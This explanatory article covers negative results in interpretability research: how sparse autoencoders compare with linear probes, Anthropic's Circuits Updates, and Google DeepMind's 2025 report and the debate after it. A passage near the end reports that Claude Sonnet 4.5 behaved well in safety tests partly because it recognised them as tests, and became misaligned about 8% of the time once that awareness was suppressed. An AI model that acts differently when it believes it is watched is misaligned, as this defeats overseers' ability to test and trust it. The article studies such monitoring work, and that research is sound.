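# Publishing negative results and dead ends in interpretability research

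## What counts as a negative result in interpretability

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Most of it today is about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Developers design the training of these models, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. Interpretability researchers try to recover those mechanisms so that people can monitor a model for dangerous behaviour, edit it, or predict what it will do in untested situations.

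A negative result is a finding that a method did not do better than its baseline (the simpler or established method it had to beat), or that an expected effect did not appear. Many of the methods interpretability researchers try do not work. Researchers in most sciences publish successes more readily than failures, which distorts the published record and is known as publication bias. Some interpretability teams now report their failures. How much a reader can learn from such a report depends on the kind of failure it describes, and in interpretability the kinds are easy to confuse because nobody has an independent list of what a model contains.

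### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. A list of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions, and most current work assumes that a model represents a concept or property as a direction in that space. A concept or property represented this way is called a feature. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the activations at the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A model can probably hold far more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once. A single number in the list then means little by itself, because it takes part in many features.

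The simplest way to look for a feature is a linear probe. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher labels a set of requests as harmful or harmless and records the model's activations on them. The probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Probes take little compute, but each one needs its own labelled data and finds only the property the researcher thought to label.

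A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network trained, without labels, to rebuild another network's activations. The encoder turns the activations into strengths for a large dictionary of units and sets most of those strengths to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each remaining unit's direction by its strength and adding up the results. The units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to one feature. Many papers call the latents themselves "features", as if this were established.

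In a miniature version of the arithmetic, the activations at "Canada" are only three numbers, (2.1, 3.0, 1.9), and the dictionary has five latents.

| Latent | Direction | Strength at "Canada" |
|---|---|---|
| country | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| North America | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| sport | (1, −1, 0) | 0 |
| past tense | (0, −1, 1) | 0 |
| poetry | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 |

The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 2). That misses the true activations by 0.1 in two places, a squared error of 0.02, with two latents active out of five. In its standard form, training minimises

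squared error + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where λ sets how heavily activity counts against the SAE. Real SAEs differ from this one mainly in size. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with about 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

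### The definition from machine learning

The most explicit definition of a negative result comes from machine learning more broadly. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) say the usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. An experiment gives a positive result if it overturns this default assumption and a negative result if it does not.

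They divide negative results into two types: a new method fails to beat the state of the art, or an existing method does worse than people expected, perhaps in a replication or because somebody has found a way it breaks. Their example of a useful failure of the second type is the 1994 discovery that training signals fade as they pass back through many steps of a recurrent neural network. This diagnosis led to the long short-term memory network, a new design that avoided the problem.

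Negative results in interpretability can involve a new method or an established one, and which type a result belongs to can change over time. If an SAE had lost to a linear probe in 2023, it would have been a new method failing to prove itself. By 2025, several large groups had built their research on SAEs, so the same loss was a disappointing result for an established tool and mattered to many more people.

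An experiment can fail to overturn the null hypothesis because the new method is no better, or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to tell. Karl and colleagues' definition counts both as negative. This gap matters more here than the choice of type, because a reader deciding whether to try the method needs to know which happened.

### No answer key

The definition also assumes that researchers can measure performance. They can do this for an image classifier by checking its answers against labels people have already assigned. An SAE is supposed to find a model's features, but no one has a list of those to check against. Sharkey and colleagues note that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubt that a model contains a single set of "true concepts". Making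 the SAE larger does not solve this problem either, since *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger SAEs may learn narrower, composite concepts as well as ones the smaller SAEs missed.

Researchers therefore fall back on measures they can compute, mainly reconstruction error and sparsity (how few latents are active). Templeton and colleagues concede that these are only a proxy for interpretability, and that they had no principled way to trade one off against the other. Their group had also tried a different sparsity penalty, which improved the proxy scores but made the latents harder to interpret.

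Artificial data show how far the proxies can mislead, because the experimenter chooses the features and so knows what the SAE should find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. They compared two SAEs that could use only five latents at a time, one with directions set by hand to match the features exactly and one with directions learned by training. The correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88 and the trained one 2.73, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one. With too few latents to cover every active feature, the trained SAE had blended features that tend to occur together, which lowered its error but meant that its latents didn't match the individual features.

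Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger test of the same kind, with 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real text, four leading SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models with some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on an automated interpretability score (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of how well a few latents pick out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

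These experiments do not prove that SAEs fail on real models. In the artificial data, features are directions that add up, and a real model may be messier. The frozen SAEs are stronger evidence against the tests than against the method, because if a half-random SAE scores almost as well as a trained one, a good score does not prove that the trained one found anything. The proxies can also understate an SAE's quality. In *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, a newer design called Matryoshka was much better at separating features from one another, although its reconstruction was slightly worse.

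One way round the problem is to test the SAE on a downstream task, which is a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, where researchers can measure success without referring to interpretability. Such a task has labels and baselines, so Karl and colleagues' definition applies again. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the comparison especially fair with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best of several ordinary probing methods for each dataset, and recorded the chosen method's score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the set. Across 113 datasets, the practitioner chose an SAE probe 14 times, and the average test score fell slightly.

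A downstream task, though, measures usefulness. An SAE might lose because its latents are wrong, or because the model has no single feature for "harmful request", in which case even an SAE that described the model perfectly would have no latent for it. Kantamneni and colleagues allow that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. So a loss on a downstream task is good evidence against using SAEs for that task, but much weaker evidence that SAEs describe the model incorrectly.

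### Negative, inconclusive, flawed or abandoned

A negative result, in the strict sense, is a test that could have shown an advantage over a baseline tuned with equal care but showed none. People in interpretability also use the word "failure" for at least three other things that don't meet this definition.

An inconclusive result comes from a test that could not have settled the question either way. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how common this is likely to be. He ran the standard SAE tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. For the steadiest tests, this threshold was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one setting of Targeted Probe Perturbation, it was 0.083, when the average score was only 0.094. In another experiment, Chanin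 trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, and on several measures a different variant won each round of training. A team that ran such a comparison only once would learn almost nothing from finding either no improvement or a small one.

A known flaw is a defect in a method that may still be worth using. The miniature SAE has one called shrinkage. With λ at 0.4, strengths of 2 and 3 give a total loss of 0.02 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.02. Strengths of 1.9 and 2.8 rebuild the activations less accurately, with a squared error of 0.08, but the total loss falls to 0.08 + 0.4 × 4.7 = 1.96. Training therefore pushes the strengths below their correct values. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. The right latents are still active, however, so a researcher who only wants to know which concepts are present loses little. Another flaw, feature absorption,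 occurs when a latent for "begins with E" fails to activate on "elephant" because the latent for "elephant" covers that case instead. This is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the latent as a detector. Whether a flaw matters depends on the use, and Smith and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one.

A dead end is a line of work that researchers have stopped because they no longer expect it to produce useful results. They base that decision on evidence, but also on the resources required, the alternatives and their hunches. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for example, reports that the team set aside an alternative sparsity penalty, though they still thought that shrinkage, the problem it addressed, was important to solve.

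### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose that an SAE probe and a linear probe both detect harmful requests with 95% accuracy. By Karl and colleagues' definition, this is a negative result for the SAE, the newer method, but it should be called one only if the test was precise. A plausible range of −1 to +1 percentage points for the true difference would rule out a useful accuracy advantage, while a range of −8 to +8 would make the result inconclusive. Even if the tie is precise, the SAE could have other benefits. Before their own experiment, Smith and colleagues held that coming close to the baseline would count in an SAE's favour if it worked in a non-trivially different way. An SAE probe uses a handful of latents that a person can try to read, which might reveal why it flags a request. That is a separate claim that needs its own test, and when Kantamneni and colleagues checked several such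 benefits, simpler methods could often provide them too.

An SAE's clear loss to a baseline on a single task is a real but narrow negative result. The cause may be that particular SAE. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data have them. Karl and colleagues raise two other possibilities, poor tuning and faulty code. A single task can also make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on just 2.2% of their datasets, and they suggest that an earlier report of a small SAE advantage, which rested on one dataset, may have used one of these by chance. Linear probes have also done badly in a narrow test. Templeton and colleagues built probe directions from only one or a few examples and could neither interpret them nor, in most cases,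 use them to change the model's behaviour. They added that this did not make probes useless in general, and linear probes did beat SAEs in Google DeepMind's 2025 experiment, which used a different task and thousands of labelled examples. A loss on one task should lower a reader's confidence in a method a little, and only losses on varied tasks, with different SAEs and from separate teams, should lower it a lot.

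A team that works on a method for six months, gets unclear results, and moves on without running a decisive test has reached a dead end but has no negative result to report. Its decision may still be sensible, and other researchers may want to hear about it, since experienced people rarely abandon six months of work for no reason. But they cannot cite the decision as proof that the method does not work. If the team had run the test, seen the method fail, and continued because it thought the cause was fixable, it would have had a negative result without a dead end. Readers can separate the evidence from the decision to stop when a write-up lists the tests the team ran, the baselines it used and its reasons for stopping, rather than saying only that the team tried the method and it didn't work.

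## Anthropic's Circuits Updates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, Transformer Circuits. The site has long papers and, since May 2023, a series of informal notes called Circuits Updates. The researchers who did the work sign each note, and in later issues a colleague often edits it, but the notes do not go through outside peer review.

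In the first issue, *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper, and it repeated the request in October 2026. The team includes an item because it may be early work that will lead to a longer publication, or because it is a minor point that the team will probably never write a paper about. The team doesn't list failure as a reason, but the second reason could include it, since few teams write a whole paper about a small idea that did not work.

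### How often the notes appear, and what they contain

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists 19 issues from May 2023 to June 2026, or one every two months. Anthropic's team still called the updates "monthly" in the August 2025 issue, but it published two in 2023, eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and at least three in 2026, counting October's.

The issues have also become shorter. The first had eight notes, while six of the seven issues since August 2025 have had only one. The June and October 2026 issues mainly summarise longer write-ups that the researchers posted elsewhere. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the same period away from fully decomposing models into interpretable parts and towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That shift may be one reason the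 issues are shorter, although the team also publishes many short notes as separate pages.

The two issues from 2023 and the three from 2026 contain 14 notes between them, which sort roughly as follows.

| Kind of note | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New finding or improved method | 7 | a better tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers |
| Correction of the team's earlier work | 2 | a puzzling result that came from poor training |
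| Theory or list of research targets | 2 | features that would matter most for safety |
| Worry about a method | 1 | "Dictionary Learning Worries" |
| Inconclusive result | 1 | early experiments on real models |
| Mixed result | 1 | turn-averaged SAEs |

None of the 14 is a negative result in the strict sense. The share may be higher in 2024, the busiest year, when the team reported setting aside an alternative sparsity penalty for SAEs. Other items from the middle years are harder to classify. The April 2024 issue opens with job advertisements, and the September 2024 issue re-examines another group's published claims about "successor heads". The "unsuccessful jailbreak" in the title of a note from the April 2025 issue is a failed attempt to make a model misbehave, not failed research. The series is mostly a record of work in progress, including some failures.

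### Early doubts about dictionary learning

Superposition is the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the first note of May 2023, Trenton Bricken and six colleagues wrote that they had run several ad hoc experiments on superposition in real models, some of them interesting but inconclusive. The experiments persuaded them that there was no easy solution, so they decided to build up a large, systematic study of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. They hoped either to find superposition in real models or to make "a significant update against" the approach. They did not say which results would count against it, which made it hard to hold them to that aim.

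In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a small, one-layer language model, and seven months later the team did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet. These successes did not remove a doubt raised in the May 2023 note. The researchers had nothing to persuade them that their sparse descriptions were the "fundamental truth" about a model, and thought they might be a convenient lens that shows some features and hides others. That doubt was still reasonable in 2026, given Korznikov and colleagues' finding that half-random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones.

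Another note in the same issue proposed a way to test for real features. If the rows of a matrix A are a model's activations, dictionary learning looks for two matrices such that

A ≈ S × D,

where D lists the directions in the dictionary and S records how strongly each one is active. A bigger dictionary usually takes more information to write down, but it can make S sparser, which takes less. The researchers estimated the total by fitting a probability distribution to the entries of each matrix and adding up −log(probability) over all of them. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, the best trade-off between this total and the reconstruction error came when the dictionary had exactly as many directions as there were true features. They wrote that finding the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist. Later work, notably *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find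 Canonical Units of Analysis*, has made a single correct size look less likely.

In "Dictionary Learning Worries", Tom Henighan and Chris Olah explained why they leaned towards SAEs over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms. They expected SAEs to be better at finding only true features, but had found them more fragile and more sensitive to training settings. They added, in a single sentence, that features which tend to occur together might be hard to separate. They had no experiment on this point, so in 2023 other researchers could learn from the remark where to look for problems, but not how severe those problems would be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the problem in a toy model in 2025.

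### Correcting their own results

Two notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) revise earlier claims. The first concerns a toy model that the team had trained on datasets of different sizes. With up to about 1,000 examples the model memorised the data, and with more than about 10,000 it learned general features. In between, the researchers could not tell what it was doing, and they worried that they had found a counterexample to their theory that models use linear features in superposition. They then retrained the model with a range of learning rates. In the better-trained models, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and general features did beyond that. The unexplained middle range was a result of poor optimisation, not a counterexample to the theory.

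The second revision took only two months. In May, the team had described small models in which several attention heads (components that move information between tokens) seemed to share a task in superposition. The task was to predict a particular token whenever a certain pair of tokens had appeared earlier in the right order. By July, the researchers had worked out how two heads could do it. One head always raises the score of the token that would complete the pattern, and the other cancels that effect unless the first token of the pair is present. This explanation left them unsure that "attention head superposition" was the right name for what they had found. Journals would rarely correct a label this minor, so without the update other researchers might have gone on using the term.

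### SAE designs and classifiers in 2024

By 2024 SAEs were the team's main tool, and many of its notes were about improving them. According to RSS Parrot, the June 2024 issue covered TopK and gated SAEs. Both designs address shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, while a gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it should be.

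In October 2024, Anthropic published *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* on a separate page rather than in an issue, but with the same lab-meeting request. The researchers compared two kinds of classifier for harmful content, one that reads SAE latents and one that reads raw activations. They trained both on synthetic data and tested them on several other datasets. Both classifiers used the model's middle layer, and the researchers used a held-out set to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in each. In some runs, the SAE's own training data included extra biology text to give it more precise biology latents. Because that SAE was specialised, those runs are weak evidence about how an ordinary one would perform.

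Later comparisons disagree. Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall benefit from adding SAE probes, but *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that SAE-based probes beat raw-activation probes, and recommends them for monitoring when computing power at inference is limited. When more is available, it recommends prompting the model with the monitoring question and then probing its activations. The value of SAE classifiers therefore seems to depend on the task and the available computing power, which a single preliminary note could not have established.

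### When an explanation matches the output but not the mechanism

Anthropic's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), also a separate note, deals with a more basic problem. Transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, use a small number of active latents to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Researchers study these latents to explain the layer, which works only if the transcoder computes its outputs in the same way as the layer. But training rewards the transcoder only for getting the outputs right.

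The toy model in the note computes absolute values, and its training data contain repeated examples. Suppose that −3 is very common in the data, and that a layer turns it into 3 by flipping the sign, as it does for every negative number. A transcoder could use one latent to detect −3 and output 3. Its output would be correct, but a researcher who read that latent would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised an answer instead of following a general rule.

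The researchers think this threatens the hope that interpretability will produce explanations people can deeply trust. But they also think the damage is limited, because a transcoder must match the model's true activations after each step. They compare this to two sorting algorithms, which would probably have to be the same if their memory contents matched after every operation.

*Cross-layer* transcoders loosen that limit because one latent can contribute to several later layers. A February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested them on a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps. The transcoders could replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which hides the intermediate reasoning. The post extends the same concern to a newer tool and thanks Joshua Batson, a member of Anthropic's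 team, for feedback. Both demonstrations use tiny models, so they show that unfaithful explanations are possible, but not how common they are in large models.

Anthropic's researchers kept using cross-layer transcoders, but they also tested their explanations by intervening on the model. In the May 2026 issue, Purvi Goel and colleagues examined two latents that both responded to the word "green". Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect on that answer. The second latent mattered when the question asked for green's numerical colour code.

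They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, where only one latent in each group affected the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the correct latent always came first, and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the text that most strongly activates each latent, which is the standard way to describe one. Adding the output words that each latent directly promotes and information about which later latents it connects to improved the score to 0.355. This is a modest success for the connection data, as the researchers say, but the score of 0.457 is close to a negative result for the standard descriptions, partly because the researchers had picked latents that those descriptions could not easily tell apart.

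### A mixed result from 2026

The June 2026 issue has the clearest loss to a baseline among the recent notes. An ordinary SAE works on one token at a time. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 300-token reply gives a researcher 15,000 activations to look through, many of them about grammar or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which would cut the 15,000 to 50. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about arithmetic and digits. The turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

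Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two SAEs on two tests. Given the active latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. Asked which set of latents described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. The researchers attribute the turn-averaged SAE's lower score on the first test to the ordinary SAE's latents for specific phrases, which make a turn easy to recognise. That is plausible, and an auditor looking for bad behaviour may care more about the second test. But the second test relies on a language model's preference, and the researchers don't report the number of turns or a margin of error, leaving further details to a longer paper.

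### What the informal format gains and loses

The main benefit of the updates is speed, since the team could publish a doubt in May 2023 and a correction in July by writing a few paragraphs for each. The updates can also record small ideas for someone to test later. In the first issue, Olah suggested that when features overlap, the connections between them must overlap too. In 2025, the team used a toy model to explore the resulting "interference weights", which are connections that are useless or harmful to the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then studied them in a trained one-layer model. The paper acknowledges that the team had earlier attributed unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku to interference "without further evidence".

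The notes lack outside criticism. An editor from the same team can catch a mistake in an experiment but is less likely to question an assumption that the whole team shares. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition itself. Cammarata argues that the tangled neurons in a well-known early image model came mostly from design problems and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, much of the work on dictionary learning in the Circuits Updates addressed an avoidable problem. But the essay is also an informal working hypothesis and needs the same independent testing.

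The notes are also hard to find and cite. The feed's descriptions of the first six issues mention no topics, so someone looking for failed SAE experiments would have to open each one. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) cites "Anthropic Interpretability Team (2024)" for a point about the promise of SAE features. The team published eight issues that year, along with several papers and separate notes, so a reader cannot tell from the name and year which work is cited, or whether it was a finished paper or a lab-meeting remark.

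Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a comparable series on LessWrong, called GDM Interp Progress Updates, which includes finished arguments as well as experiments. In 2025, the team used the series to report that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published in the series later that year, explains the team's change of direction.

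## Google DeepMind's 2025 report on sparse autoencoders and what followed

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes and announced that it was moving its effort elsewhere. Smith and colleagues published the result in a collection of research notes that they did not think would make a good paper. The team had put much of its energy into SAEs but could not tell how well they worked. It reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems later, such as detecting whether a model is deceptive, they should already make something possible that simpler methods do not. So it looked for a task that it could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that seemed to favour SAEs.

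### The prediction and the test

The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. A probe trained for this task can learn three kinds of pattern. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears in new samples. A spurious correlation, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless prompts, holds throughout one source of data but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. With enough data, a probe stops fitting noise. How well it works out of distribution (OOD), meaning on test data that differ in kind from the training data, then depends on how much it relies on the true signal.

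The researchers expected SAEs to help with that. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can weight every number in the activations, so it can pick up many small correlations at once. A sparse SAE probe can use only a few latents. If each latent stands for one concept, and harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, the sparse probe should find those concepts and pick up little else. The team therefore predicted that SAE probes would not beat the linear probe on familiar data but might do so on OOD data.

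The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The OOD prompts came from different sources, and the researchers had altered some of them in ways not found in the training set, so that some harmful prompts looked harmless and some harmless ones looked harmful.

### What the probes scored

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data, where it misranked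 about one pair in a thousand.

Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on five or more latents came close to the linear probe, though a small gap usually remained. They were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on OOD data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data had not included the chat model's own replies, so it trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. Both approaches helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

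Part of the loss comes from information missing from an SAE's reconstruction. The researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. With the original SAEs, the probe's score dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data.

The linear probe did so well that no SAE probe could have beaten it by a useful margin. This dataset could therefore hardly have confirmed the team's prediction, though the team could not have known that beforehand. The size of the failure is also uncertain. The researchers write in the results section that five latents largely close the gap, but in the summary they write that about 20 are needed to fit the training data and that OOD performance is still "distinctly worse". If the gap was small, the SAE probes came near the team's own standard for a promising method, which was to approach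 the baseline by a different route.

SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team fixed this flaw and several others before the final comparison. The fixes probably helped the linear probe too, so the scores understate what SAEs contributed. However, simpler methods might have found the same flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by running a linear probe over a large body of general text and reading the passages that activated it most.

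### From one result to a decision

Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have led them to deprioritise SAE research. They could not tell why the SAEs had underperformed. Gemma may have no simple concept of harmful intent. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. Or they may have represented the spurious correlations as well as the true signal, so that a sparse probe was no more likely to rely on the signal. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

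Similar failures elsewhere were decisive for the team. It cited Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) on steering (changing a model's behaviour, here by editing its activations). Successes against clear baselines were few and mostly came from contrived settings. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field soon and that the field had probably over-invested in them. But it did not call them useless, and said it might return to them if their main flaws became easier to fix.

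These failures are not fully independent, because some of the researchers overlap. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the post and the unlearning study. Only *AxBench* came from a separate group, although the post also mentions that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. The overlap is unlikely to have biased the results against SAEs, since these researchers had built a large public collection of SAEs. But they may share ideas about which tasks are a fair test.

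### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues' study is the strongest of these because it does not depend on one task. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They probed Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from another group. They compared SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 latents, with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and small neural networks.

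The simulated practitioner gained nothing from SAE probes when training data were plentiful and balanced. The researchers expected this, because a linear probe already works well with good data. They therefore set up four harder conditions in which a short list of meaningful latents should help.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain |
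| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | no meaningful gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | eight datasets with changes such as translation | often worse than logistic regression |

When data was scarce or unbalanced, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe for up to 40 of the datasets because it scored best on validation data. However, choosing SAE probes did not raise the average test score.

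One latent shows how an SAE probe can fail under distribution shift. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

The study also shows that an apparent SAE advantage can shrink when the baselines improve. The SAE probes' win rate was 2.2% when every probe read only the last token of the prompt. It rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value across the whole prompt. The researchers then gave the baselines a similar ability by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. They suspect that a similarly weak baseline explains the small SAE advantage in Anthropic's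 2024 classifier note.

The researchers compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a downstream task. It is unclear from this count whether few people had run such tests or few had published the failures.

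### The dispute over what the loss meant

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher whose work the post cites as a promising use of SAEs, discussed the DeepMind result in a debate on X that one participant copied into the post's comments. He was glad that the team had run the experiment but thought it had tested the wrong claim. Marks argued that it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they became less sure whether even an optimal SAE should outperform dense probes.

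Marks also argued that the team had drawn too narrow a lesson. A linear probe that only sorts prompts explains nothing about the model, so Marks does not count it as interpretability. In Marks's view, when such a method beats an SAE, the task did not need interpretability, and researchers should become less confident in the whole field. If another interpretability method beats the SAE, they should become less confident only in SAEs. Conmy agreed with most of this and had already become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort put into them.

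Nanda replied to Marks that the change of view rested on several failed tasks, known flaws such as missing features, and a shortage of convincing successes. Nanda would have accepted a score slightly below the baseline, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. Nanda added that team members disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved, and that it was awkward to announce the overall change of view alongside one of its several causes.

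Marks has the stronger case on the experiment itself. Nanda's argument from the gap works for probes on single latents but is weaker for probes on five or more, which nearly matched the baseline. The accumulated failures support Nanda better, especially for anyone who hoped SAEs would be broadly useful.

Other experiments could separate the two views. Marks suggested letting a person use the latents' meanings to decide which ones a probe may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance to the task. On two of three datasets, dropping the less relevant latents raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. A commenter on the DeepMind post proposed predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would avoid penalising an SAE because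 the model's idea of harm differs from the labellers'.

### The change of strategy at Google DeepMind

In December 2025 the team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for AI safety, find a "proxy task" on which they can measure progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. SAEs are one of its case studies. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and now thinks it would have progressed faster by measuring success on proxy tasks. It says its prediction about sparse probes seems to have been mostly false. In a footnote, it gives one counterexample, in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

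Another case study comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in these tests, partly because it could tell they were tests. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this much simpler method, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to help.

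The SAE results were one of several reasons for the new strategy. Nanda and colleagues also say that newer models show more behaviour worth studying, and that ambitious interpretability work by many groups had disappointed them. They now think the best argument for the new approach is that it seems to have more impact. One commenter objected that judging research by its expected impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. The team concedes that this might be true of its advice to limit exploration to a few weeks, and agrees that part of the field should pursue basic science.

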